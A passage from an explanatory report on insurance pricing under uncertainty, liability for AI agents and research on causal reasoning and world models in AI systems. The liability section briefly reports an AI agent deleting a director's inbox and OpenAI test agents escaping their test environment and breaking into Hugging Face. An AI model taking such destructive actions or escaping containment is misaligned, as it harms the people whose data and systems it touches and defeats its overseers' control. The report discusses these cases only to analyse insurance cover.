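| Distance from the present climate (from 0 to 2) | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| Average calibration error | 0.0013 | 0.0063 |
| Correlation between calibration error and attribution error | 0.76 | 0.36 |

The calibration error was five times as large in the hot climate. An error of 0.6 percentage points is substantial for an event that occurs on 2.1% of fire days, even if that frequency roughly doubles there. The distance comes from a classifier, as in the method of Ben-David and colleagues, so it can provide a warning before outcomes are known.

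As the last row shows, choosing the models with the lowest calibration error was a fairly good way to find those with accurate attribution estimates under the mild shift, but a poor way under the severe one. An insurer would therefore have less basis for choosing a model when the choice mattered more. ROC-AUC was a weak guide in both climates.

The real models also disagreed about individual days. Their ROC-AUCs were all between 0.86 and 0.89, but on two thirds of the days with extreme growth, some estimated that warming since pre-industrial times had raised the risk and others that it had lowered it. On average over all days, every model estimated that warming had increased the risk, and the highest estimate of the ratio of present to pre-industrial risk was only 1.18 times the lowest. The combined model attributed 17.5% of the present risk to climate change, with a 95% interval from 9.7%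 to 27.0%. If insurers' models behave similarly, insurers can trust their totals for a large region more than their prices for single houses.

Chou and colleagues could partly correct the estimates by reweighting the data and using observed outcomes to adjust for the models' errors. But in the simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time for the pre-industrial climate and 60% for the hot one. The 380 cases also provide less evidence than 380 independent cases would, because many of those days belong to the same fires.

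### Liability for AI systems

Fires and hurricanes at least follow known physics and have some history. Insurers now face claims for harm caused by AI systems, including agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. An agent may move money or change software, and it can be hard to work out why something went wrong. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It identifies two obstacles to pricing such losses: agents leave few records of what they did, and they do not always behave in the same way.

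Most existing policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because they may have to pay for AI losses they did not consider when they set the premium. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent. They published the report in July with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies and insures AI agents.

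Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC has an obvious interest in convincing businesses that their existing cover is inadequate. News coverage widely credited it with the estimate, but the report takes the figure from a fact sheet by Aon, an insurance broker. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, also attributes the figure to Aon. Aon may benefit from demand for new cover too, and three of its employees are among the report's many co-authors.

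A more basic reason for caution is that silent exposure is very hard to measure. The same report quotes the view that portfolio managers probably don't know how exposed they are, because they haven't asked their customers about AI. If so, the 90% figure can only be a rough judgement. It also measures only the share of exposure that is silent, not how large the exposure is or how many claims will follow. It still seems likely that most policies don't mention AI.

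### Exclusions and new cover

Insurers' own behaviour suggests that they take the exposure seriously. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, a part of Verisk that writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what they cover:

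| Form | What the insurer no longer covers if generative AI causes it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

Jergler interviewed a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. Regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions filed, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers with approval do not necessarily use the exclusions. AIG and Chubb have the option to use them, and AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically.

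Some insurers have gone further. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes an "absolute" exclusion by Berkley that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Such broad wording can backfire because it is unclear whether it applies to predictive text or old clinical software, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous terms against the insurer.

Exclusions are less common in cyber insurance. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, considers who would pay for such an attack. The victim's cyber policy may well pay, since such policies usually cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible. The agents' operator is less likely to be covered, because its liability policy may require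 a wrongful act by the company itself.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks from cover would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. Marsh acts for the customers, who would lose cover. An exclusion protects the insurer from a loss it cannot price, but leaves that loss with a business that may be even less able to estimate it.

A few insurers now cover AI explicitly. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that CFC and others are adding AI wording to their existing professional and cyber policies. Munich Re offers a separate policy for errors by AI models, with a limit of up to $50 million. The largest AI companies want billions of dollars of cover, but the head of one specialist insurer told the Wall Street Journal that cover on that scale does not exist. Low limits are to be expected under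 Knightian uncertainty, because they cap an insurer's losses if it misjudges the probability of a claim.

### Prices without a claims history

The limited data available suggest that AI incidents are rising, but more slowly than AI use. Trout and colleagues combined public records into an index of AI incidents and another of AI use. Each year from 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled and use grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the two years. The researchers warn that the data are noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

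Meanwhile, the largest claims have grown. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline later had to compensate a passenger. More recently, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in Google's AI search summaries. That sum is a demand rather than a proven loss. But if the average cost of an incident has risen more than fivefold, the cost per unit of use has increased even though incidents have become less frequent.

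The technology also changes during a policy. The length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so it may grow eightfold over a one-year policy. This does not make the risk eight times as large, but last year's claims involved agents that did different work. Rapid change also helps insurers, because they can learn from experience sooner. Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with ten years for cars and fifty for nuclear power plants.

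They therefore propose that insurers test each system and use the results in place of some of the missing claims data. Testers can measure how often an agent fails at typical tasks, try to manipulate it, or feed it faulty data to see whether it recovers. Some insurers already use such simulations to price policies. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose estimating risk more finely, for each episode of work, from the customer, the task and the trace of the agent's actions.

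Tests work better for common failures than for rare ones. Suppose an agent completes 2,000 test tasks without a serious error. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15%. If the agent performs 100,000 tasks a year, that rate would produce 150 serious errors, and at €5,000 each they would cost €750,000. Annual losses could therefore be anywhere from zero to €750,000 after a test with no serious errors, and they could be higher if real tasks differ from the test or someone learns how to deceive the agent.

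In catastrophe-model terms, testing an agent measures something like the hazard, and the agent's permissions limit the damage. An agent that can refund at most €100 without approval cannot lose €1 million in one payment. But insurers have no equivalent of atmospheric physics for working out which rare failures are possible or how often they occur. One failure could also affect thousands of customers at once if they all rely on the same model, so a limit on each policy protects the insurer much less than it appears to.

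Trout and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion of direct damage, though Rosanes notes that this is not a forecast. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and virtually none above that. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, many restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to bear part of any future loss.

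## What causal knowledge robustness requires, and how much current models have

Catastrophe models use engineers' knowledge of how wind damages a roof, because claims data alone do not show why losses happen. Motor insurers have a similar problem with telematics devices, which record how somebody drives. Suppose customers who accept a device average 0.052 claims a year and customers who refuse one average 0.088. These rates alone do not show whether claims would fall if the insurer put a device in every car.

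### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The two claim rates describe an association, which is a pattern in the data. An ordinary model can learn it and use it to predict how many claims a customer with a device will make. Putting a device in every car is an intervention, because it sets a variable from outside. Statisticians write the two quantities differently:

- E[claims | device] is the average among customers who have a device.
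- E[claims | do(device)] is the average if the insurer fits a device to every car.

Suppose that half of the customers are careful and average 0.04 claims a year, the other half are careless and average 0.10, and the device changes nobody's driving. If 80% of careful drivers and 20% of careless drivers accept it, customers with a device average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.052 claims a year, and those without one average 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.088. Carefulness is a confounder because it affects both who accepts a device and who crashes. But the insurer could see the same two rates if all its customers were equally careful and the device prevented crashes.

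| Why customers with a device claim less | With a device | Without a device | After every car gets a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers accept it more often | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| The device prevents crashes | 0.052 | 0.088 | 0.052 |

A model fitted to the old records would forecast 0.052 for the new portfolio. If the device does nothing, actual claims will be 35% higher than forecast. The insurer's decision therefore causes a harmless covariate shift if the device works and a concept shift if it does not.

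More records of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same records. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalizes this point. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the theorem as showing that knowing all the associations in a system is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

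Causal effects can still be learned despite the theorem. If the insurer had recorded how careful each customer was, and was confident there was no other confounder, it could calculate the claim rate after the intervention as 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.070. It could also fit devices to randomly chosen cars and compare them with the rest. The first method requires an assumption about causes and the second requires an experiment, neither of which comes from the old claim rates.

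A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a customer who crashed without a device would also have crashed with one. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Better Think Thrice* that we can observe only one of the two outcomes for one person at one moment.

Even a perfect experiment may not show whether a warning device would have prevented a particular customer's crash. Suppose a trial finds that 88 in 1,000 drivers crash without the device and 52 in 1,000 crash with it. If the device never causes a crash, it would have prevented 36 of the 88 crashes, so the chance that it would have prevented this customer's crash is 41%. But if it prevents all 88 crashes and causes 52 others by distracting drivers, it would certainly have prevented this customer's crash. The trial results are consistent with any probability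 from 41% to 100%. Setting a price rarely requires this kind of knowledge, but deciding who is liable for a crash may.

### Why broad robustness requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind asked whether an agent can cope with distribution shift without causal knowledge. "Agent" here means anything that makes decisions to achieve a goal, including a person or a simple classifier.

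They describe the agent's environment as a network of variables, in which each variable's probabilities depend on its direct causes:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | causes of v₁) · … · P(vₙ | causes of vₙ)

An intervention replaces one of these factors and leaves the others unchanged. The agent observes some of the variables, makes a decision and receives a utility, which measures how good the result is. Its regret, δ, is the expected utility of the best possible decision rule minus that of its own rule.

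The shifts in the theorems are local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables. Examples are giving every car a device or adding 10 km/h to every car's speed. The agent may also face a mixture, in which each of several interventions happens with a known probability. It knows what has changed but cannot retrain under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt prove three results:

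- If an agent makes the best possible decisions under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal network for all variables that affect the utility.
- If its regret is never more than δ, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate network. For small δ, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.
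- Conversely, an approximate causal network is enough to make decisions with low regret under such interventions. For small errors in the network, the regret grows in proportion to the error.

The proof finds the point at which an agent's decision changes. Suppose an insurer can accept or decline a portfolio at a premium that covers 0.06 claims per car. With probability 1 − p, every car will get a device, and with probability p, something else will prevent all claims. If r is the claim rate when every car has a device, the expected rate is (1 − p) · r. An insurer that always decides correctly will accept once this rate falls to 0.06.

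If the insurer declines for small values of p and starts to accept at p = 1/7, then r = 0.06/(1 − 1/7) = 0.070. The insurer must therefore know, in effect, that the device does not prevent crashes. If the device did prevent them, r would be 0.052 and it would accept even at p = 0. Repeating this with other mixtures recovers the rest of the network, including variables that the agent never observes directly.

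"Learning a causal model" here therefore means only that the agent's decisions contain the same information as the model, so somebody could in principle extract the model from them. The agent need not store anything like a diagram of causes or be able to explain its decisions.

### What does not follow for an agent that faces few shifts

The theorems require low regret under local interventions on every variable in the environment, a far stronger condition than most models ever meet. Suppose the only change is that a rival takes half of the insurer's customers without devices, regardless of how they drive. Customers with a device still average 0.052 claims, and those without one 0.088. The old model stays correct whether or not the device prevents crashes, so an insurer that faced only this change would not need to know which is true.

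A model that stays accurate in one new region may have learned nothing about causes. Training on several regions, as invariant risk minimization does, still covers only a few of the possible interventions. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to a smaller set of shifts to reveal only part of the causal network.

Other assumptions limit what the results mean for insurance:

- The decision must not affect the outcome through the environment. This excludes the lender whose high interest rates cause defaults, although Richens and Everitt expect that the theorems could extend to such cases.
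- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment. An insurer that had to accept every customer at a fixed price would reveal nothing by doing so.
- The results hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions have finely balanced probabilities, for example where a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average.
- The list of variables stays the same. Richens and Everitt say that adding new variables or selecting cases in a biased way does not fit naturally into their framework.

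The fixed list of variables limits a causal model most when risks are new. An insurer could have a perfect causal model of ordinary driving and still have no variable for a faulty remote update. The guarantee that a causal model is sufficient also holds only if the agent knows which intervention has occurred. Even with a correct model of how phone use causes crashes, an insurer may not know that young drivers have started to use their phones more.

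Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that carry out plans. Their agent can see the complete state of a finite environment whose rules never change, and it can reach any state from any other. A world model here means the probability P of moving to each new state after each action. The agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of every P, with an error of at most

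√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

An agent that can pursue longer goals or fails less often must therefore have a more accurate model. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when P is 50%. When P is 0.5%, the chance of a 1-in-200-year event, the error can be as large as 1.05 points, about twice the true value. So an agent can be very competent without a useful estimate of how likely the rare events that matter most to an insurer are.

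The environment's rules stay the same here, so this result is not about distribution shift. Richens and colleagues also show that nothing useful about P can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on its next step. So neither result implies that a model that only predicts next year's claims contains a model of how crashes happen.

### High scores on CLadder

Testing a language model in the way these theorems require would take an impractical number of interventions, so researchers usually ask it causal questions instead. Zhijing Jin and colleagues released one of the most popular tests, CLadder, in 2023. The program generates yes/no questions about associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Each question comes with a description of a situation, including which variables affect which and usually some probabilities. A question might be whether a treatment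 would increase the chance of recovery.

Language models' scores on causal reasoning tests have risen from barely above chance to over 90%. To examine what these scores mean, Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% on them when it could reason before answering.

They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on superficial features of the text, including its length, the first two probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase". The forest had no representation of what causes what, but its accuracy was 87%. For many questions about treatments, comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease is almost enough to answer them. For one type of question, the answer depends only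 on whether the question contains a "not", and the forest answered all of these correctly.

Language models could have learned these shortcuts too, because copies of CLadder have been public for years. Clarke and colleagues trained four smaller models that had probably not seen it. Their accuracy started between 52% and 64%, then passed 80% after 2,000 example questions and 94% after 16,000. The smallest model improved about as quickly as one ten times its size.

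Clarke and colleagues also removed the background and the description of the causal graph from each question. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers removed one or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models' accuracy was still 11 to 21 percentage points above chance.

These results are strong evidence that a high CLadder score doesn't prove causal reasoning, but weaker evidence that models cannot reason causally. A reader who understood causation could sometimes guess the missing graph from the variable names. Comparing two probabilities is also the correct method for simple questions with no confounder. A model may therefore reason causally when it has the full question and guess when it does not.

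Scores on individual question types support this more favourable reading. On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened in a system governed by fixed rules rather than probabilities, the forest scored 49%, no better than chance. GPT-5.5 scored 70% when it answered directly and 94% when it reasoned first. The forest's shortcuts cannot explain that result, although subtler patterns might. GPT-5.5 also scored 95% on a version of CLadder whose causal relations contradict common sense, so it was not just recalling familiar facts.

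However, this ability did not carry over to CounterBench, a test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. All the commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tried, including GPT-5.5 with reasoning, scored between 49% and 52%. The random forest scored 79%, so CounterBench must contain shortcuts of its own. These shortcuts make it a poor test of which models can reason, but a model that could reliably work out counterfactuals should still have done better than chance.

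Asking for explanations makes it harder to succeed by guessing. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 65 out of 100. Half the score depends on whether the answer itself supports each causal link it claims, and half on whether it covers the mechanisms and constraints the question calls for. Another OpenAI model graded all the answers, so the scores partly reflect which answers that model tends to rate highly.

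### Finding a cause by experiment

All these questions tell the model which cause and effect to consider. An insurer whose claims have risen has to work that out first. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether language models can do this in simulated systems such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards. The model has to find out why a system's output has fallen and recommend a repair.

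Each system has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The model can run 15 experiments and write code to analyse the results. In each experiment, it either measures 400 units as they are or sets any combination of controls on 400 new units. In one greenhouse, for example, the plants receive water about 12 times a day, but the best setting is about 26. Too little watering damages the leaves through hidden steps. Soil moisture also correlates with yield, but only because both depend on the planting date.

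A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known repair. The researchers accept an answer only if the model also gives a mostly correct account of the causes. On a set of 54 systems, they accepted 43% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 32% from its GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are averages, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the same systems ranged from 22% to 43% over three runs.

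Models repaired more systems than they could explain. GPT-6 Astra's repairs worked in 53% of cases, but the success rate depended heavily on the type of problem:

| Problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
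| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for the two OpenAI models come from three runs on six systems of each type, so 6% is a single success in 18 attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 systems of each type. The subgroup problems also contain a second cause that needs its own repair. Claude Opus 5.5 found the exact treatment rule for the subgroups three times, but omitted the other repair each time. The common difficulty may therefore be continuing to search after finding one cause. An insurer would have the same problem if claims rose because of both phones and a new habit of reporting scratches.

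Chen and colleagues recorded every experiment, so we can see where the models went wrong. In their first runs, the two OpenAI models tested a relevant control on its own and in the helpful direction in almost 90% of cases. But they tried a complete working repair in only about half, and in the rest they had usually missed a second control or the right setting. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the relevant controls in the helpful direction in only 44% of cases. Models that tried a working repair nearly always recommended it.

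### Comparing the models with simpler methods and with people

A short script with no language model repaired almost as many of the 54 systems as GPT-6 Astra did. The script takes one set of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the output, and tests the top three in both directions. It then tries different settings for the best one or two. On the full set of 540 systems, the script repaired 53% and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 37%.

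The script had an advantage over the language models because it kept all its data in memory, whereas they saw only their latest result and their own notes unless they used code to look up earlier data. But it described the causes poorly and never repaired a system with two independent causes or a subgroup problem. Its success on other systems shows that a working repair is not good evidence of causal understanding, since testing a few likely controls is often enough to find one.

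The researchers also used realistic names and units but assigned each control's causal role at random, so that a model can't succeed by recalling facts. Knowing how greenhouses work doesn't help, and may mislead a model into testing the wrong control. The test is therefore closer to investigating an unfamiliar technology than a familiar one. It probably underestimates how well models would do on real systems, where background knowledge can rule out most of the 25 controls.

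The evaluation included no human comparison, so nobody knows whether experienced engineers would repair more than 53% of these systems in 15 experiments or find the second cause more often. The only human input was one person's labels for 48 steps in a related set of tasks, which the researchers used to check an automatic grader.

In the related tasks, the model receives the causal question in advance. For example, it might have to request data from a simulation to determine whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the yes/no questions correctly with at least one way of organising their work. On harder tasks, such as choosing a treatment that helps without harming a protected group, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 94%.

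Success on these questions did not predict success at repair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the harder tasks but repaired almost none of the failing systems. GPT-6 Astra, which was best at repairs, scored at most 94% on the yes/no questions and 77% on the harder tasks. These tasks allowed only four turns, which may have hurt models that investigate more slowly. The results suggest that an insurer could rely on a model more to answer "does this device reduce young drivers' claims?" from suitable data than to answer "why have young drivers' claims risen?"

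### Gains from tools, experiments and training

Some of these failures may come from the test setup rather than an inability to reason. When Chen and colleagues let the models see the whole conversation instead of only their notes, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%. Part of that gain may be chance, because a repeat under the original rules gave 48%. The same change raised the rate of the small open model Qwen3.8-27B from 4% to 19%, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. Allowing 30 experiments instead of 15 raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17% to 30%, which suggests that it can make at least some use of causal evidence.

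Dividing up the work can also help. *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used 744 published social-science studies to test whether models can design a study of a policy's effects. For telematics, a good design might compare the change in claims after one country made the devices compulsory with the change over the same period in a similar country that did not. It would also state the assumption that, without the requirement, claims in the two countries would have followed the same trend.

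The best model, GPT-5.1, scored 0.578 out of 1 and chose the same statistical approach as the original study 49% of the time. Giving separate copies of a model different jobs, such as proposing a theory, choosing a method and criticising the result, improved scores by up to 25%. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so newer ones may do better. The test also scores each design against the published one, although there is often more than one valid way to study a policy.

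Lin and colleagues tested a check that requires no further training. The model answers a question, answers it again after a change to the facts, and answers a third time after a second change restores the original facts. If the first and last answers differ, the model starts again. The check took about four attempts on average across their experiments, and it improved the accuracy of small open models on counterfactual versions of mathematics and programming problems. But agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, and a model that sees its first answer may just copy it.

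Training on causal questions produces large gains, but it is hard to tell what the models have learned. After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four smaller models in Clarke and colleagues' study scored between 59% and 72% on a different test, CounterBench, where they had previously scored at chance. The random forest did even better, so the models may have learned shortcuts that work on both tests.

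Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that a language model should not be used to choose the correct causal graph. In their method, the model only answers questions such as whether one variable would change after an intervention on another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each possible graph. They report that this method beats training the model directly by an average of 24% on graphs with up to 24 variables.

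That result calls for caution because the correct answer to every question in the larger test is "no", so a program that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The main example also wrongly treats the chain A → B → C and the fork A ← B → C as graphs that observational data could in principle tell apart, when both imply exactly the same associations. Separating the questions from the final decision is still reasonable, and the simple script in ACED shows how much a fixed procedure can achieve.

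Insurers can only sometimes run experiments like those in ACED. A motor insurer can fit devices to randomly chosen cars and count the claims a year later, but being better at choosing experiments helps little with hurricanes or rare failures of AI agents.

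## Reasoning about whole systems

An insurer can know why each customer might suffer a loss and still badly misjudge the total, because one failure may affect many of them at once. Spotting this takes global reasoning, which here means reasoning whose answer depends on many parts of a system jointly, not on any few of them. The phrase has no single agreed meaning. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a measurable property of a task. Other researchers study whether a model's many separate answers form one consistent picture of a city or a solar system, which is a different ability.

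### The globality barrier

Suppose each of 14 firms depends on exactly one other, and a list gives the 14 links in random order. The links form either one ring of 14 firms or two rings of seven. In what Abbe and colleagues call the cycle task, a model must decide whether two particular firms belong to the same ring. If there is only one ring, the two firms are on opposite sides of it.

Reading six of the links does not help. Six links are too few to close a ring of seven or to connect two firms seven steps apart, so any six look the same whether there is one ring or two. Counting how often each firm appears in the list doesn't help either, because in both cases every firm appears once as a customer and once as a supplier.

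The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of input symbols, or tokens, that give any useful information about the answer when combined with a count of every token in the input. Formally, for an input of N tokens, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions satisfies

I(X[S], P̂; Y) ≥ N^(−c) for some constant c

X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, P̂ for the token counts and Y for the answer. I is mutual information, which is zero when Y is independent of the tokens and counts. For rings of n firms, the globality degree is at least n, so it grows with the number of firms.

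Abbe and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to answer the question directly. The training needed grew roughly exponentially with n. Their smallest model, with 10 million parameters, had not learned the task for n = 7 or more after 100,000 training steps.

An easier version of the task shows how a model can seem to reason globally without doing so. With 24 links placed at random between 24 points, a transformer soon predicted with over 80% accuracy whether two points were connected. Further tests suggested it was using a shortcut, such as the number of links at each point, which helps because a point with many links is more likely to be connected to any other.

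Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They prove this for one variant of the cycle task, with either one ring or three, under technical assumptions about the training. A large and deep enough transformer could solve the cycle task with the right settings, but training would not reach them.

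### How intermediate steps help

People would solve the ring problem by starting at one firm and following the links. A transformer can do the same if it writes down each firm it reaches. Finding the next firm takes only one link, so each step has a globality degree of 3, however large the ring is. Deciding whether a row of k bits contains an odd number of ones has a globality degree of k (for k up to half the input), but keeping a running answer reduces the degree of each step to 2.

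Letting a model write intermediate text is not enough by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to models that can do this but learn only from whether the final answer is right. In their successful experiments, the training examples showed the model which steps to write.

A model that has learned the steps may still fail on a longer problem. A transformer trained on paths of six links solved every new example of that length but failed on paths of twelve. It succeeded when the researchers let it see only the question and its latest step, so that every step looked the same however many came before. With a similar method, models trained to add numbers of up to 10 digits could add 18-digit numbers.

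These results concern small models trained from scratch on a single task. Today's chatbots have learned from huge amounts of text to work through problems in steps, and they can write programs that follow links, so they may still be able to answer such questions despite the barrier. But the barrier explains why an answer given without intermediate steps or a program deserves less trust when it depends on the whole system.

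### Correct directions from an incoherent map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that gives good directions has learned a map. They trained transformers on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each example gave the start, the destination and a series of directions, such as "north" or "south-west". The models never received the true map of Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

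One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks through the streets. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map, though. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a program could ignore the board and pick columns at random, and almost all its moves would be legal because columns are rarely full.

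Vafa and colleagues therefore checked whether the models' answers were consistent with each other. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible from both. On this test, where a perfect map would score 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-walk model 0.50. They also tried to reconstruct the map from the random-walk model's routes. The result contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional random errors could not explain the result.

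They then forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with randomly chosen legal ones:

| Share of turns replaced | Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The training data explain much of the difference. Shortest routes never include recovering from a wrong turn, so a detour puts the first model in situations absent from its training. This is distribution shift, even though Manhattan's streets are the same. Random walks include many odd routes, so a model trained on them is better prepared for detours.

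In a later study, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) challenge the idea that the random-walk model has no coherent map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to represent a different intersection, the model usually chose the turn that would be right from the new position.

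The model failed mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. On long trips far from the destination, the pattern for the true position can weaken until another dominates, and the model then picks a turn that is legal at a different intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct pattern, success on a test with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%.

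The original conclusion holds up better for the shortest-route model, in which the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. A passenger would get lost either way, but the remedies may differ. Training on long, unusual trips might be enough for a model that has a map but loses track of its position.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also predict a system almost perfectly without learning the rule that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in positions, even in solar systems it had not seen.

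The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor, although a model that had learned the law from the orbits should have needed few examples. A program that searched for formulas matching these predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. All five formulas were wrong, and three did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly.

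Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the design of the experiment. The original model received positions as labels for 7,000 separate intervals per coordinate, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary coordinates and added small errors during training to make the models more robust. What the models learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

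| Past positions available | Force readable from internal activity (R²) | Shape of the orbit readable from internal activity (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

R² is 1 if a linear formula can recover the quantity exactly. With 100 positions, the model in effect fitted an ellipse and continued it. With two positions, it had to infer how the planet's motion was changing, which depends on the force.

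The ellipse model predicted more accurately, because using many positions averages out errors. An analyst choosing by test score would therefore pick it, even though it lacks the law of gravity. If a collision knocked a planet off course, the old ellipse would be useless, but the law would still give the new path from the planet's new position and velocity. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based model to cope better with such changes, but they did not test this. They showed only that the force is present in the model's activity, not that the model could use it for a different task.

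### What newer systems do in unfamiliar games

The taxi and orbit models were small, and each learned one thing. ARC-AGI-3 tests leading general-purpose models on unfamiliar turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

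The score rewards efficiency as well as success. For each completed level it is

(human actions / model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model scores 1% for the level. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved the game but used many more actions than the person did.

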